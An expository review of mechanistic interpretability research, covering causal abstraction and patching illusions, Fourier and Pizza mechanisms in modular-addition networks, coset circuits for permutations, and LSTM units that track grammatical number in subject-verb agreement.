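The researchers could find each number separately up to the fourth layer, but only the total by the eleventh. Between those layers, every informative hypothesis was only partly accurate. Of the partial sums, x + y fitted best, probably because GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens, so when it processes y it can use x but not z. The hypothesis that some state determines the total scored perfectly at every layer, but it is compatible with any method of adding the numbers.

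Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an IIA of 70 per cent means that an algorithm is mostly right or completely misleading. To find out, they test hypotheses that assign different algorithms to different inputs. For example, the network might add x and y first for some inputs, and y and z first for others. They measure the IIA and the share of inputs for which the hypothesis specifies an intermediate step. When the required accuracy was high, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms. In a second task, on the logic of "and", "or" and "not", single algorithms covered at most about half of the 64 inputs at perfect accuracy, while one combination covered 88 per cent.

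This is a good measure of coverage, but dividing the inputs has a drawback by Davies's standard. Each division replaces a broad pattern with narrower ones, and a hypothesis with a separate piece for every few inputs would describe a list.

### Patches that act through dormant directions

A network's variable may be spread over many neurons, so Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search instead of testing neurons one at a time. This method rotates the axes of the activation space until some of the new axes behave like the proposed variable. Each axis is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. But the search keeps any direction that changes the output in the right way, so it may find one that the network does not normally use.

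Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ also carries x, but it has no connection to the output. The unit h₂ could change the output, but it is dormant: its value is always 0.

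Patching from a source of 5 into a base of 1 along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally gives h₁ + h₂ its source value, 5, and leaves h₁ − h₂ at its base value, 1. h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2, while h₃ stays at 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the real signal. But the patch took information from h₁, which does not affect the output, and sent it through h₂, which the network does not normally use.

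Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence about Mary and John going to a shop that breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary", the name that occurs once. They patched in activations from sentences with the first two names in the other order, and measured how much this reduced the lead of the right name's logit over the wrong one's. A direction they found in one MLP reduced the lead by 46.7 per cent. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent, and patching the MLP's whole activation slightly increased the lead. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, with reductions of 140.7, 127.5 and 123.6 per cent. (Anything over 100 means that, on average, the wrong name came out ahead.)

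The same mechanism could explain why fact edits work in layers that causal tracing did not identify, since an edit can also activate a dormant path.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions. They apply the test to h₃, which carries the signal in the small network. Removing the part of its direction that cannot affect the output leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, which seems to show that the test rejects a good direction. But the 1.8 depends on leaving the vector at its shortened length. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling this one to that length gives 5 again. What is left of the dormant direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because the small network has only one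 output. This example therefore cannot settle whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues have a better point about GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so moving the logits halfway is a large effect for one component. On either view, the direction fails the test of control. However, a high success rate would not be sufficient evidence. In experiments on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed the answer but lost their effect once the disconnected part was removed.

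### When the map supplies the answers

A rotation is a fairly simple way to match activations to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the match, or alignment map, can be any reversible function. They prove that a perfect match then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network, on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
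2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
3. In every layer, some state or other would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The important assumption is that inputs stay distinct. If a network's state still identifies its input, a complex enough map can effectively act as a look-up table, computing the algorithm's answer from the states and then substituting a state that makes the later layers produce that answer.

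Their experiments went further than the proof by including networks that cannot do the task. With non-linear maps, the IIA reached 100 per cent on the Mary and John task in language models with random weights. The largest model they tested began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model had finished training.

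That contrast favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify the preference. The network may encode some variables non-linearly, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task itself.

Their results also suggest testing a map on cases that were not used to train it. When they tested a non-linear map on new names, the IIA was low, as one would expect if the map had memorised its training cases. This test does not protect against dormant directions, since Makelov and colleagues had already evaluated theirs on new names, places and sentence templates. A careful study therefore needs a separate check for dormant directions, and it should also run the same search on an untrained network.

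In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose using linguistic theory to limit the maps in advance. In one of their Turkish examples, n becomes ŋ (the sound at the end of "sing") before g. If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching it off should turn "seŋge" into "senge". They report no results yet, but this approach would make a hypothesis easier to refute.

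### Matching claims to evidence

Two papers from 2026 try to turn these lessons into general rules. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung is about association, such as whether an activation tends to occur when the model refuses a request. The middle rung is about intervention, such as whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The top rung is about counterfactuals, such as whether the model would have refused a particular prompt it answered if the activation had been different.

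Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They had to judge how strong a claim verbs such as "encodes" make, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of false results. Researchers often show that patching a component changes the output and then call that component *the* mechanism. The patch shows that the component is sufficient to change the output, but other components might be sufficient too, and the model might not need this one.

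They class the claim that a component is necessary as a counterfactual, which they consider hard to establish. This seems too pessimistic for individual prompts, because a researcher can rerun a network on exactly the same input with the component ablated, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. The hard parts are choosing what to replace the component with and generalising from the tested prompts to all others.

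Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Ablation may show that a component is relevant to addition, but the component could carry a partial sum, detect the plus sign or only keep later activations in their normal range. They recommend stating the operation in advance and using it to predict which quantities should change and which should not. They also treat the choice of what to examine (neurons, directions or circuits) as a hypothesis, because a pattern may be stable at one level and not at another. Networks with different individual components can still share an algorithm.

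All these interventions cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Reading the weights can remove that limit. In the network with three hidden units, the weight from h₁ to the output is 0, so h₁ cannot affect the answer for any input. A researcher who can follow the calculation from beginning to end can use the weights to answer the questions of breadth and coverage for every case at once. That is much harder in a language model. In GPT-2 small, a single MLP has about 2.4 million output weights (768 × 3,072), and the model uses the same weights for many other tasks.

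## Reading an algorithm from the weights of modular-addition networks

Addition modulo 113 is a small enough task for researchers to trace most of a network's calculation through its weights. Totals of 113 or more wrap around, so 100 + 50 becomes 150 − 113 = 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, so researchers can test them all, but a network could also memorize the answer to each.

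Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of these pairs and tested it on the rest. The network takes three tokens as input (a, b and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. Each number has its own embedding of 128 learned values. The layer has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, the network answered almost all the unseen pairs correctly, which it could not have done by only memorising the training pairs.

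### Turning sums into rotations

The method that Nanda and colleagues found places the numbers on a circle. At frequency k, the number n is k·n/113 of a full turn from the starting point. Its angle is wn, where w = 2πk/113, and its coordinates are cos(wn) and sin(wn). The method adds two numbers by adding their angles. A full turn brings a point back to where it started, so sums that differ by a multiple of 113 land on the same point.

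The network has coordinates to work with, not angles, so it needs some trigonometry:

1. The embeddings convert a and b into cosines and sines at a few frequencies.
2. Attention and the MLP combine them into the coordinates of a + b:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

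   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A network can do this easily because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that can serve as weights. The result is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other answer.
4. The network adds these scores across its frequencies to get the logit of c.

For 100 + 50 at frequency 14, the number 100 is 44/113 of a turn round the circle, because 14 × 100 = 1,400 is 44 more than a multiple of 113. Similarly, 50 is 22/113 of a turn round. The coordinates are about (−0.768, 0.640) for 100 and (0.341, 0.940) for 50, and the identities in step 2 combine them into (−0.864, −0.504). That point is 66/113 of a turn round, which is the position of 37, because 14 × 37 = 518 is 66 more than a multiple of 113.

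One frequency gives the right answer only a tiny lead. At frequency 14, the wrong answers 29 and 45 both score 0.998 against 1 for 37. This happens because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113, so numbers that differ by 8 are next to each other on this circle. Other frequencies put the numbers in a different order. The network uses five, and with equal weights they score three of the candidates as follows:

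| Frequency | 37 (right) | 45 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

By symmetry, 29 scores the same as 45, and 21 the same as 53. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 21 and 53, with about half the score of the right answer.

### Evidence from each stage of the network

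A Fourier transform expresses any pattern over the 113 numbers as a sum of waves, with 56 possible frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embeddings, only six frequencies had substantial strength, and later parts of the network used five of those. The attention patterns and neuron activations were also periodic. Arbitrary codes for the numbers would be unlikely to have this structure, but periodicity alone does not show what the network computes.

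The output weights, which turn the activations of 512 neurons into 113 logits, are more informative. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce these weights with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of their size. Nanda and colleagues found that, along each direction, a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance in the neurons' contribution across input pairs. A weighted sum of the five scores in step 3 explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

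Most single neurons fit the account as well. For 433 of the 512, a formula with products of at most two sines or cosines, all at one frequency, explained over 85 per cent of the variance. Attention can supply such products, because a head multiplies the information from each position by a weight that itself depends on the input. In this network, the weight that a head puts on a is close to

½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

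and nearly all the remaining weight goes to b. Multiplying these weights by the waves in the embeddings gives terms such as cos(wa) cos(wb). Two heads do this, while the other two mainly make the embeddings stronger.

Finally, Nanda and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the calculation and measured the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Giving all 113 possible answers equal probability results in a loss of about 4.7.

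| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |
| keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

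The weights show what the ten directions carry, and the network does better when everything else is removed. The remainder therefore looks like noise rather than a second method that the network needs. Without this evidence, the damage from removing the ten directions would prove little, since removing Davies's nutrient supply would also cause damage. Four more runs from different random starting weights gave the same results, with three or four key frequencies each. The frequencies varied between runs. One run used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

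### From memorised pairs to a general mechanism

The network did not use this method at first. It soon got every training pair right while failing on most others, and its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply only after thousands more passes through the training data. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such delayed jumps, known as grokking, in 2022.

To see what happens during the delay, Nanda and colleagues used two measures based on the finished network's key frequencies. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the logits keep only those frequencies, so it falls as the Fourier mechanism develops, even if memorised answers still interfere with the network's output. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. A memorised list is spread over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones should hardly affect it. High excluded loss therefore means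 the network no longer relies on memorised answers, even for pairs it has seen.

These measures divide training into three phases:

- **Memorisation** (up to about pass 1,400): excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is getting the training pairs right without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation** (to about 9,400): excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses barely change.
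- **Cleanup** (to about 14,000): test loss suddenly drops as the memorised answers disappear.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step, seems to drive the switch from the list to the Fourier mechanism. The Fourier mechanism needs smaller weights than the list does, so weight decay favours it once it works. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never generalised. With enough training data, the delay in generalising disappeared.

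For thousands of passes through the training data, the network contained both a list of memorized answers and a general mechanism that was still forming. Someone who looked only at its poor test score would have concluded that it had just the memorized answers.

Networks do not have to memorise the training examples before they generalise. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) modified the architecture before training so that every vector in the residual stream had the same length. Training and test accuracy on modular addition then rose together from the start. Fixing attention to weight all tokens equally also removed the delay in test accuracy, which counts against the idea that attention has to do the multiplying.

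### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the method described above "the Clock" and asked whether networks always learn it. Using modulus 59, they compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights are constant. An attention head with constant weights cannot multiply one input by another, but the second network still learned modular addition.

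The proposed explanation is a method called the Pizza, which uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all come to 4 o'clock, and the midpoints of all three pairs are on the line that runs through 2, the centre and 8. Every other total has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint.

This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the totals are 4 and 8. The formula for the logits has the same weakness:

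|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite points, which narrows the gap between the right answer's score and the others. The Pizza's advantage is that it needs only absolute values, which two neurons can compute with the identity that Lehman and Stanley used.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting the embeddings down to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. With one circle, this network got 32.8 per cent of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another,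 while the ordinary transformer got every pair right.

As the role of learned attention gradually increased, networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Many used neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers in this study had circular embeddings, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless treats the circle as a robust regularity and cites seven studies for it, including this one. The criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the rejected networks may have been nearly circular, but correct addition is not enough to show that a network uses a circle.

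Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. They downloaded trained models of both kinds from Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the neurons at one frequency. In the Clock, these inputs would depend only on a + b and so trace the edge of a circle. In both kinds of model they filled a disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do. They also prove that the Clock's circle cannot arise if each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and the waves meet certain symmetry conditions. They find that trained networks nearly always meet these conditions, and conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

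This is good evidence about the neurons' inputs. Zhong and colleagues had mostly measured the network's outputs, where the distance between a and b mattered much less in the ordinary transformer. Both findings could be right if the networks start from the same disc but differ in how well the later steps remove the effect of distance.

### How neurons get a product from a sum

If neurons receive only sums of waves, something else must produce the products in step 2. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the neurons themselves can do this. They studied a network with 512 neurons and no attention, trained on addition modulo 23. After training, each neuron had one frequency and one phase φ, the point in the cycle where its wave starts. Its input was proportional to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), and its output weight for answer c was proportional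 to cos(wc + 2φ), with the phase doubled.

The algebra is simplest for neurons that square their input, which He and colleagues use in their theory. (Their trained networks mostly used the ordinary function max(0, x).) The square is

[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)]² = 2cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)]

Now multiply by the output weight and average over neurons whose phases are evenly spaced round the circle. Every term that still depends on φ cancels, which leaves

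cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c))

A single neuron may favour a wrong answer, but the errors cancel across the group, which He and colleagues compare to a majority vote. The first factor weakens the signal when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle, as in the Pizza algorithm. Summed over all 11 frequencies, this effect produces two smaller peaks, at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the correct answer, 14, gets the highest logit, while 10 and 18 get peaks half that height.

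He and colleagues also explain why different runs end up with different frequencies. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts strongest and has the best-aligned input and output phases grows fastest and crowds out the rest.

### Matrices or cosets?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the Fourier algorithm to other groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and can always be undone. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, and so do the 120 ways of shuffling five cards, where combining means doing one shuffle after another. The order matters when combining shuffles, unlike in addition.

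In the algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues describe, the embeddings turn each element into a matrix (a square grid of numbers), the neurons multiply the two matrices, and the output weights compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm reduces to the Fourier algorithm. In a network trained on shuffles, two of the patterns that the algorithm predicts explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only those two patterns, the loss fell by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues had the same kind of evidence for modular addition.

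In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task but reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that test for cosets, which here are sets of shuffles that share a feature, such as moving card 1 to place 5. They found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1.

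Suppose the first shuffle moves card 1 to place j, and the second moves whatever is in place k to place 5. Together they move card 1 to place 5 exactly when j = k. A neuron can detect this by adding a number from each shuffle. The first contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on j, and the second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on k. The sum is zero only if j and k match. Since an ordinary neuron also outputs zero for negative sums, the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 facts of the form "card i goes to place j", and together they identify the shuffle.

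Stander and colleagues tested predictions of this account on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution should ruin the cancellation, and accuracy fell to 0 per cent. Reversing both signs should make no difference, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Replacing each neuron's function with the absolute value should help, since one neuron could then do the work of two. This did lower the loss, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

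Chughtai and colleagues read their measurements correctly. Stander and colleagues prove that a network which counts the cosets two shuffles share will produce logits that correlate with those of the matrix algorithm. A formula can therefore explain most of the variance and pass ablation tests even when the network uses a different algorithm. The same caution applies to the figures for addition, although there the weights and single neurons also support the formula.

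For Davies's purposes, the coset network resembles Syst, his reading system with one component for each letter in each position. Each of the 25 facts holds for 24 of the 120 shuffles, and the same neurons test for it no matter which two shuffles were combined to produce the result.

### Approximate cosets and the number of frequencies

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, try to unify the accounts of addition and of shuffles. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. Since 91 = 7 × 13, any number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is in the coset 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and in the coset 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number from 0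 to 90 in both.

A prime such as 113 has no useful cosets of this kind because its only factors are 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues instead use *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that are close together on the circle for one frequency. At frequency 14, where numbers 8 apart are neighbours, 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53 form an approximate coset around 37. At frequency 35, the nearest neighbours of 37 are 79 and 108, and 45 is almost opposite it on the circle. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a neighbourhood, and only the right answer is at the centre of all of them. This interpretation also fits the worked sum above, with the same numbers.

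It follows that a network needs surprisingly few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues assume m frequencies chosen at random with equal weights, and ask when the right answer will lead every other by more than δm. With probability at least ρ it will, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, a probability of 90 per cent and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough. For n = 1,130, eight are enough. The number grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, which mathematicians write as O(log n), while the number of pairs grows with n².

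Their experiments fit this well. The number of frequencies in trained networks rose roughly logarithmically across a wide range of prime and composite moduli. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings are an exception and learn about n/2 frequencies. Adding either a trainable embedding or another layer sharply reduces that number, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

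They present the approximate Chinese remainder theorem as one abstract algorithm behind the Clock, the Pizza and the coset networks. It convincingly describes what the networks have in common, but does so by leaving out how they combine a with b. Their claim for other groups is still a conjecture. Yildirim's experiments also suggest that addition and shuffling differ in practice. The fixed-length vectors that removed the delay for addition prevented networks from generalising on shuffles at all within the training time.

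### Multiplication and image generation

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that earlier studies of modular multiplication found all the frequencies in use because they listed the numbers in the wrong order. This had made multiplication seem to need a different and much messier method. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and the exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For instance, 9 = 3² and 27 = 3³, so their product is 3⁵ = 243, which is 17 modulo 113.

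Nguyen trained a transformer like Nanda's to multiply modulo 113, then sorted the numbers by exponent and looked for periodic patterns. Four key frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons had over 85 per cent of their strength at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The network apparently multiplies by adding exponents on a circle. Nguyen found the same pattern with ten primes and, for 113, in about 80 per cent of random starts.

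The result is a reason not to call a network a bag of heuristics just because its activity looks disorderly. Nguyen reports no ablations, however, so the evidence shows only that the network contains the right waves. How it uses them is inferred from the case of addition.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mechanism in an image generator. The researchers trained it on pictures of the letters A to W, which stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Given two letters, it had to draw the letter for their sum. When each number always had the same picture, the attention layer carried separate waves for the two numbers, a and b, and the next stage contained products of these waves in the combinations that the identities in step 2 require. Yildirim notes that pretrained language models also develop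 Fourier features for arithmetic.

### One combining mechanism and 113 separate entries

Modular addition is about as clear a case as neural networks offer of one mechanism covering every input. All 12,769 input pairs go through the same attention heads, neurons and output weights, and the same ten directions carry the sum for each pair. If the network handled each pair with a separate mechanism, keeping only those ten directions should have badly damaged its performance, but the loss fell. The Clock, Pizza and coset proposals differ on how the network combines the two numbers, but none of them gives each pair its own mechanism.

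The Pizza algorithm complicates the picture, because a single circle is almost no help when the two numbers being added lie opposite each other on it. In this algorithm, the mechanism shared across inputs has to be the set of circles taken together.

If the network uses this algorithm, we should be able to control its answers. Turning the point for a + b by the angle w at each key frequency should add 1 to every answer, so the network would answer 38 instead of 37 to 100 + 50. Nanda and colleagues' four lines of evidence do not include this experiment, but the output weights match the formula so closely that a different result would be surprising.

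Selectivity is almost impossible to test because the network only adds, so it has no other behavior that an intervention should leave unchanged. A network trained on two operations would be better for this test.

The formula leaves about 5 per cent of the variance in the logits unexplained, and 79 neurons do not fit the single-frequency description well. The network does better without the unexplained part of its logits, so these gaps are only weak evidence against a shared mechanism. The account of how attention and the neurons form the products is less certain. Proving the network's accuracy from its weights would test that account more strictly.

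Chughtai and colleagues describe the embeddings in the networks they studied as memorised look-up tables, and the description fits the addition network too. The values in its table follow a regular pattern, but the network doesn't compute them when it runs. For example, nothing in it calculates that 50 belongs 22/113 of a turn round the circle at frequency 14. It learned the 128 values for 50 during training, separately from those for 49 and 51.

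Each entry is nevertheless a common factor for a narrower pattern. The number 50 occurs in 225 of the 12,769 pairs. Replacing its embedding with the one for 51 would make the network treat 50 as 51 in all 225 pairs, so 100 + 50 would give 38. This follows from the architecture, because the rest of the network receives no other information about the number. Davies asked for this kind of revision.

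The combining mechanism is therefore causally systematic relative to the pattern "a and b lead to a + b modulo 113", and each embedding is causally systematic relative to the pattern "pairs that contain this number". The network is not systematic relative to the pattern that takes every number to its place on the circle, because it stores the 113 places as separate entries. This is close to the 21-axiom version of Evans's theory, which has a separate entry for each word and one shared principle for combining them.

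The network would have no useful embedding for a number that never appeared in training, so it could not add that number to anything, however good its combining mechanism was. Changing the modulus from 113 to 114 would move almost every number to a new angle. The identities in step 2 would stay the same, but the embeddings and output weights would need to be revised entry by entry.

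## Switching off the units that track grammatical number

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with its subject, "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. With addition modulo 113, researchers could test every input and follow the whole calculation through the weights. They can do neither for verb agreement, because there are endlessly many sentences and choosing the verb is a tiny part of what a language model does. Most of the evidence comes from disabling or changing parts of a network and seeing which verbs it gets wrong.

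The usual test gives a network the start of a sentence and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the correct verb form than to the wrong one. Tal Linzen and colleagues introduced it for LSTMs in 2016, with mixed results. In 2018 Kristina Gulordava and colleagues reported near-human accuracy from LSTMs trained only to predict the next word. The networks also did fairly well on grammatical but meaningless sentences, made by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type, so they were not relying only on which words usually occur together.

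Other researchers suspected that a network could be using a shortcut, carrying forward the number (singular or plural) of the first noun in the sentence. In "The keys to the cabinet", that noun happens to be the subject.

### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz and colleagues examined the English network from Gulordava's study, which has two layers of 650 LSTM units. They set each unit's activation to zero, one at a time, and reran the test on several kinds of sentence. Two units stood out, 988 and 776. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent.

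| Sentence | Intact | Without 988 | Without 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | 82 | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | – | 79.2 |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
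| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | – | 39.9 |
| sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9 | – | 75.3 |

Ablating unit 988 lowers accuracy only on sentences with a singular subject, and ablating unit 776 lowers it only on those with a plural subject. The drop is largest when another noun of the opposite number comes before the verb, with accuracy falling to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. No other single unit has a consistent effect of this size. The network still handles sentences like "the boy greets" when either unit is ablated.

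### How the gates store and release a number

In an LSTM cell, the forget gate scales the old content and the input gate scales what the new word offers. In "the boys near the car greet", the plural unit works roughly as follows:

1. At "boys", the forget gate closes, which clears the old content, and the input gate opens. The cell takes on a strongly negative value, its code for a plural subject.
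2. Over the next words the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0. If the cell holds −0.90 and "car" offers +0.90, gates of 0.98 and 0.02 leave the cell at −0.86, so the plural survives.
3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The unit's outgoing weights then raise the scores of plural verb forms relative to singular ones.

The singular unit does the same for singular subjects. (In both, the input gate closes one word late. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.)

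To find what controls the timing of the gates, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression model to predict, from the activity of all the units, how many grammatical phrases were still open at each word. Unit 1150 was among the units that contributed most to the prediction. Its activity stays high from the subject to the main verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them, and then drops abruptly.

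The weights show how unit 1150 could control the number units. Its connections to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming connection, and its connections to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below it. So while unit 1150 is active, it pushes both units to retain their stored number and block input from new nouns.

The ablation evidence for unit 1150 is weaker. Removing it alone did not have the consistent effect that removing 776 or 988 had. Lakretz and colleagues also disabled all the syntax-related units together. This hurt performance on sentences with an intervening noun more than disabling random groups of the same size did, though in one condition the difference just missed statistical significance. Unit 1150's role in the timing is plausible mainly because the weights fit that role so well.

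The network still handles agreement in short sentences because other units also encode number. After leaving out units 776 and 988, the researchers could still decode the subject's number from the rest of the network, but only until the next noun. In "the boy near the cars", the decoded number changed to plural at "cars". They identified ten units that encode the number of the most recent noun, and disabling all ten impaired agreement in the easy sentences.

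So this network combines a heuristic, "match the latest noun", with a more selective mechanism that can store the subject's number. The two sometimes conflict. Even when the network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units almost always held the right number, so the short-range units may have outweighed them.

### Twenty Italian networks

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the search in 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights, but removed units cumulatively, beginning with the most important. When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, every network fell to chance accuracy before losing four units. As the networks lost more units, accuracy dropped to about 10 per cent, so they were nearly always choosing the singular verb. They seem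 to have treated singular as the default and stored mainly the plural.

Nineteen of the 20 networks had a unit with the same pattern of gates. In seven of them, the unit stored both singular and plural, with a positive value for one and a negative value for the other. A few units also carried grammatical gender, which Italian adjectives have to match.

By Davies's standard, a unit that stores both singular and plural is a better candidate for a common factor than the pair of units in the English network, because it covers both kinds of subject. In the English network, singular and plural subjects depend on different units, so the pattern "the verb matches its distant subject" splits into two narrower patterns that share at most their timing.

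### Sentences inside sentences

If so few units do the storing, the network should have trouble remembering two subjects at once. Lakretz and colleagues tested this with Italian sentences like these, given here in English:

- **Successive:** "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows"
- **Short nested:** "The son that the boy observes avoids"
- **Long nested:** "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids"

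In the long nested sentence, the unit has to store the number of "son" until "avoids", so it cannot also store the number of "girl". The short-range units cannot carry the number of "girl" to "loves" either, because "fathers" comes just before that verb. The successive sentence should be easy, because the first verb comes before the second subject and the unit is then free to store the second subject's number.

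The network made almost no errors on successive sentences and performed well above chance on the outer verb of nested ones. It did worse on the inner verb, but was still above chance in short nested sentences. In long nested sentences whose two subjects differed in number, it fell below chance on the inner verb because it usually gave that verb the number of the outer subject.

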